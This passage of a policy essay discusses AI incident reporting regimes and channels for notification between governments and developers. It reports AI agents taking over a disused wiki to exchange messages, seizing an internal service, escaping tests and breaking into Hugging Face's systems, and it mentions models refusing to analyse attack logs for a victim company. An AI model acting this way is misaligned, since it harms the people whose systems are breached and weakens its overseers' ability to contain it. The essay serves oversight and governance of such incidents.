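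So far the Commission has had to press for information. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that, as of September, OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew about it. OpenAI did file a report on a spring incident in which its agents took over a disused German wiki to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when that report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

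The duties China imposes mostly concern what a public service shows its users, such as illegal content. They might not cover an agent that escaped from a private test in Shanghai, though China's separate cybersecurity rules could, and some of those set short deadlines. Chinese guidelines issued in September 2025 also cover more serious incidents, including cyberattacks generated by AI and tampering with models. They sort incidents at generative AI services into ten types and four levels of severity, and set out what a company should do before, during and after one. Zhang and colleagues think Chinese regulators should go further and require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safeguards.

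### Notice within 24 hours

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has proposed a stricter system for the United States. The proposal, set out in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The company might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a programmer without security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident. The company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response.

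Ortega's definition matters more than the deadline because it also covers near misses. OpenAI would have met or nearly met a 24-hour deadline in July, because the clock would have started when it linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to its agents. But on 5 July its staff had already learned that agents had taken control of an internal service. If the company had claimed that its tests could contain the agents, that discovery would have weakened the claim, and the government would have heard about it by 6 July, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Officials might not have stopped the tests, but they would have known which company to ask when a victim came forward.

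As it stands, Ortega's proposal would not have produced that warning, because it covers only models released to the public, and an unreleased research model drove most of the attack. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write similar cases for models they use only internally, and the events of July are a strong reason to require this.

For a 24-hour deadline to work, someone must also be available to receive the notice at any hour. All three of OpenAI's alerts and much of the attack came on a Saturday or Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, and OpenAI now pages staff day and night about the most severe alerts. Governments could exchange duty officers' numbers with each large developer. They should test the line regularly, as the Moscow and Washington operators do by exchanging poems.

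### From one government to another

A company's report to its own government might go no further. California's emergency office and attorney general may pass SB 53 reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Before passing a report on, state officials must weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. A report of an incident in San Francisco would reach Beijing only if California told the federal government, which then decided to send an alert. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict what officials can share from companies' assessments of their internal models.

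Few countries are ready for the next step either. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) graded 24 countries on 22 indicators for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. They used public information up to the end of August 2026.

| Capability | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
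| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40 percent |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Under 30 percent |

The assessment probably rates some countries too highly, because an arrangement can look stable on paper even if nobody has used it in an emergency. It also leaves out military AI. Still, the pattern is plausible. A government can monitor risks by itself, but it can notify another country only if it has somebody to call and is willing to reveal a problem. Qiao and colleagues recommend common reporting forms, specialist contact points in each country and agreed deadlines for replies.

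The European Union may be able to help, because its rules apply to both American and Chinese developers that offer their most capable models in Europe. The AI Office could notice before Washington or Beijing that an OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model had failed in the same way. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, though they have the United States and its allies in mind. An agreement with China would be much harder to reach, but Brussels could at least suggest that Washington and Beijing call each other.

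### Direct links between developers

Companies could also contact each other directly. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew what to ask, they connected their investigations in about a day, without an official to introduce them. Two developers in different countries could work as quickly. An engineer at Alibaba who found an unfamiliar agent in the company's systems could send the agent's network addresses to Anthropic and ask whether it was theirs.

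The American rivals OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on safety in the summer of 2025 by testing each other's public models (Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025)). But Fortune reported that in July 2026 AI executives were publicly asking OpenAI for details of the break-in, which suggests that they could not get them privately. In September three state lawmakers called on the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

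Links between American and Chinese developers would face more obstacles, and trade secrets are among the most serious. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that American officials allege Chinese developers have built comparable systems more cheaply by training them on the output of American models, a technique called distillation. A company that believes this will not want to tell a Chinese rival how its model behaved. But the engineer at Alibaba only needs to know whether the agent belongs to Anthropic and how to block it, and neither answer would help anyone build a model.

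Export controls are a greater worry, because a company cannot always tell what the government will restrict. A detailed account of how an agent got out of a test could count as controlled technology, while a list of addresses probably would not. Reporting a problem can also provoke new controls. In June 2026 Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned the Trump administration of a flaw that might let users defeat the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. The administration responded with broad export controls, and the models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Cybersecurity experts later disputed the warning. This episode may make developers hesitate to tell anyone about a flaw, at home or abroad.

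Those controls may also have indirectly affected the response to the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with two Anthropic models, but both refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Tom's Hardware reported. Z.ai's model had led the publicly available alternatives while the controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Hugging Face did not need Z.ai's permission, because anyone can download the model. A direct line to Anthropic might have helped more quickly, if someone there could have approved an exception for a company under attack.

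Liability gives companies another reason to stay quiet, since an admission of involvement could later be used in court. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but a Chinese company or prosecutor might be less forgiving. The EU's rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing does not bind courts outside the EU. Governments could agree that nobody may use the first message about an incident as evidence of fault, while leaving victims free to sue over the damage. Without such a rule, a company's lawyers will want to approve every message, which will slow communication over the link.

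Competition law is probably the easiest obstacle to deal with. It forbids rivals from fixing prices or agreeing to hold products back, so a safety pact to delay new models could break it. But telling a rival which addresses to block does not restrict what either company sells. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to concern them, and they could issue a similar statement about AI incidents.

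A direct link should therefore carry only a question about whose agent is involved, the technical details needed to recognise and block it, and a request to shut it down. The companies could send these messages through the two countries' computer emergency response teams, much as Washington and Moscow planned in 2013 to exchange details of malicious software. China's national team already works on AI and helped write the country's AI safety framework. This route would be slower than a call between engineers, but both governments would see the messages, so a Chinese employee would be less likely to be accused of working for a foreign power.

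### Discoveries a government may want to keep

A government may also want to keep secret what a company has told it. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages, bank payments and software updates. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies described this disclosure and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked for a pause and wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

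The US government has good reasons to keep cryptographic weaknesses secret. If the details leaked, criminals could exploit the weaknesses before anyone had repaired the affected systems. The National Security Agency also intercepts foreign communications, so it might want to use a weakness as well as repair it. Chinese officials know this and would probably suspect that any American warning about cryptography was incomplete.

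The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can count on such discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories. That seems right, because a Chinese model could find the same weakness within months. Each government would then know about the weakness but not whether the other did, while banks and hospitals in both countries remained exposed.

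An incident channel does not need to carry discoveries of this kind while they stay in the laboratory. They would be harder to leave out if the model that made them escaped or was stolen. Washington could send Beijing a list of addresses to block without mentioning that the model might be able to break Chinese encryption. The warning would be accurate, but Chinese engineers would prepare for a much less dangerous model.

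A weakness in cryptography could also affect the channel itself if its messages relied on the same mathematics. The 1963 hotline did not have this problem, because no advance in mathematics could break its one-time tapes.
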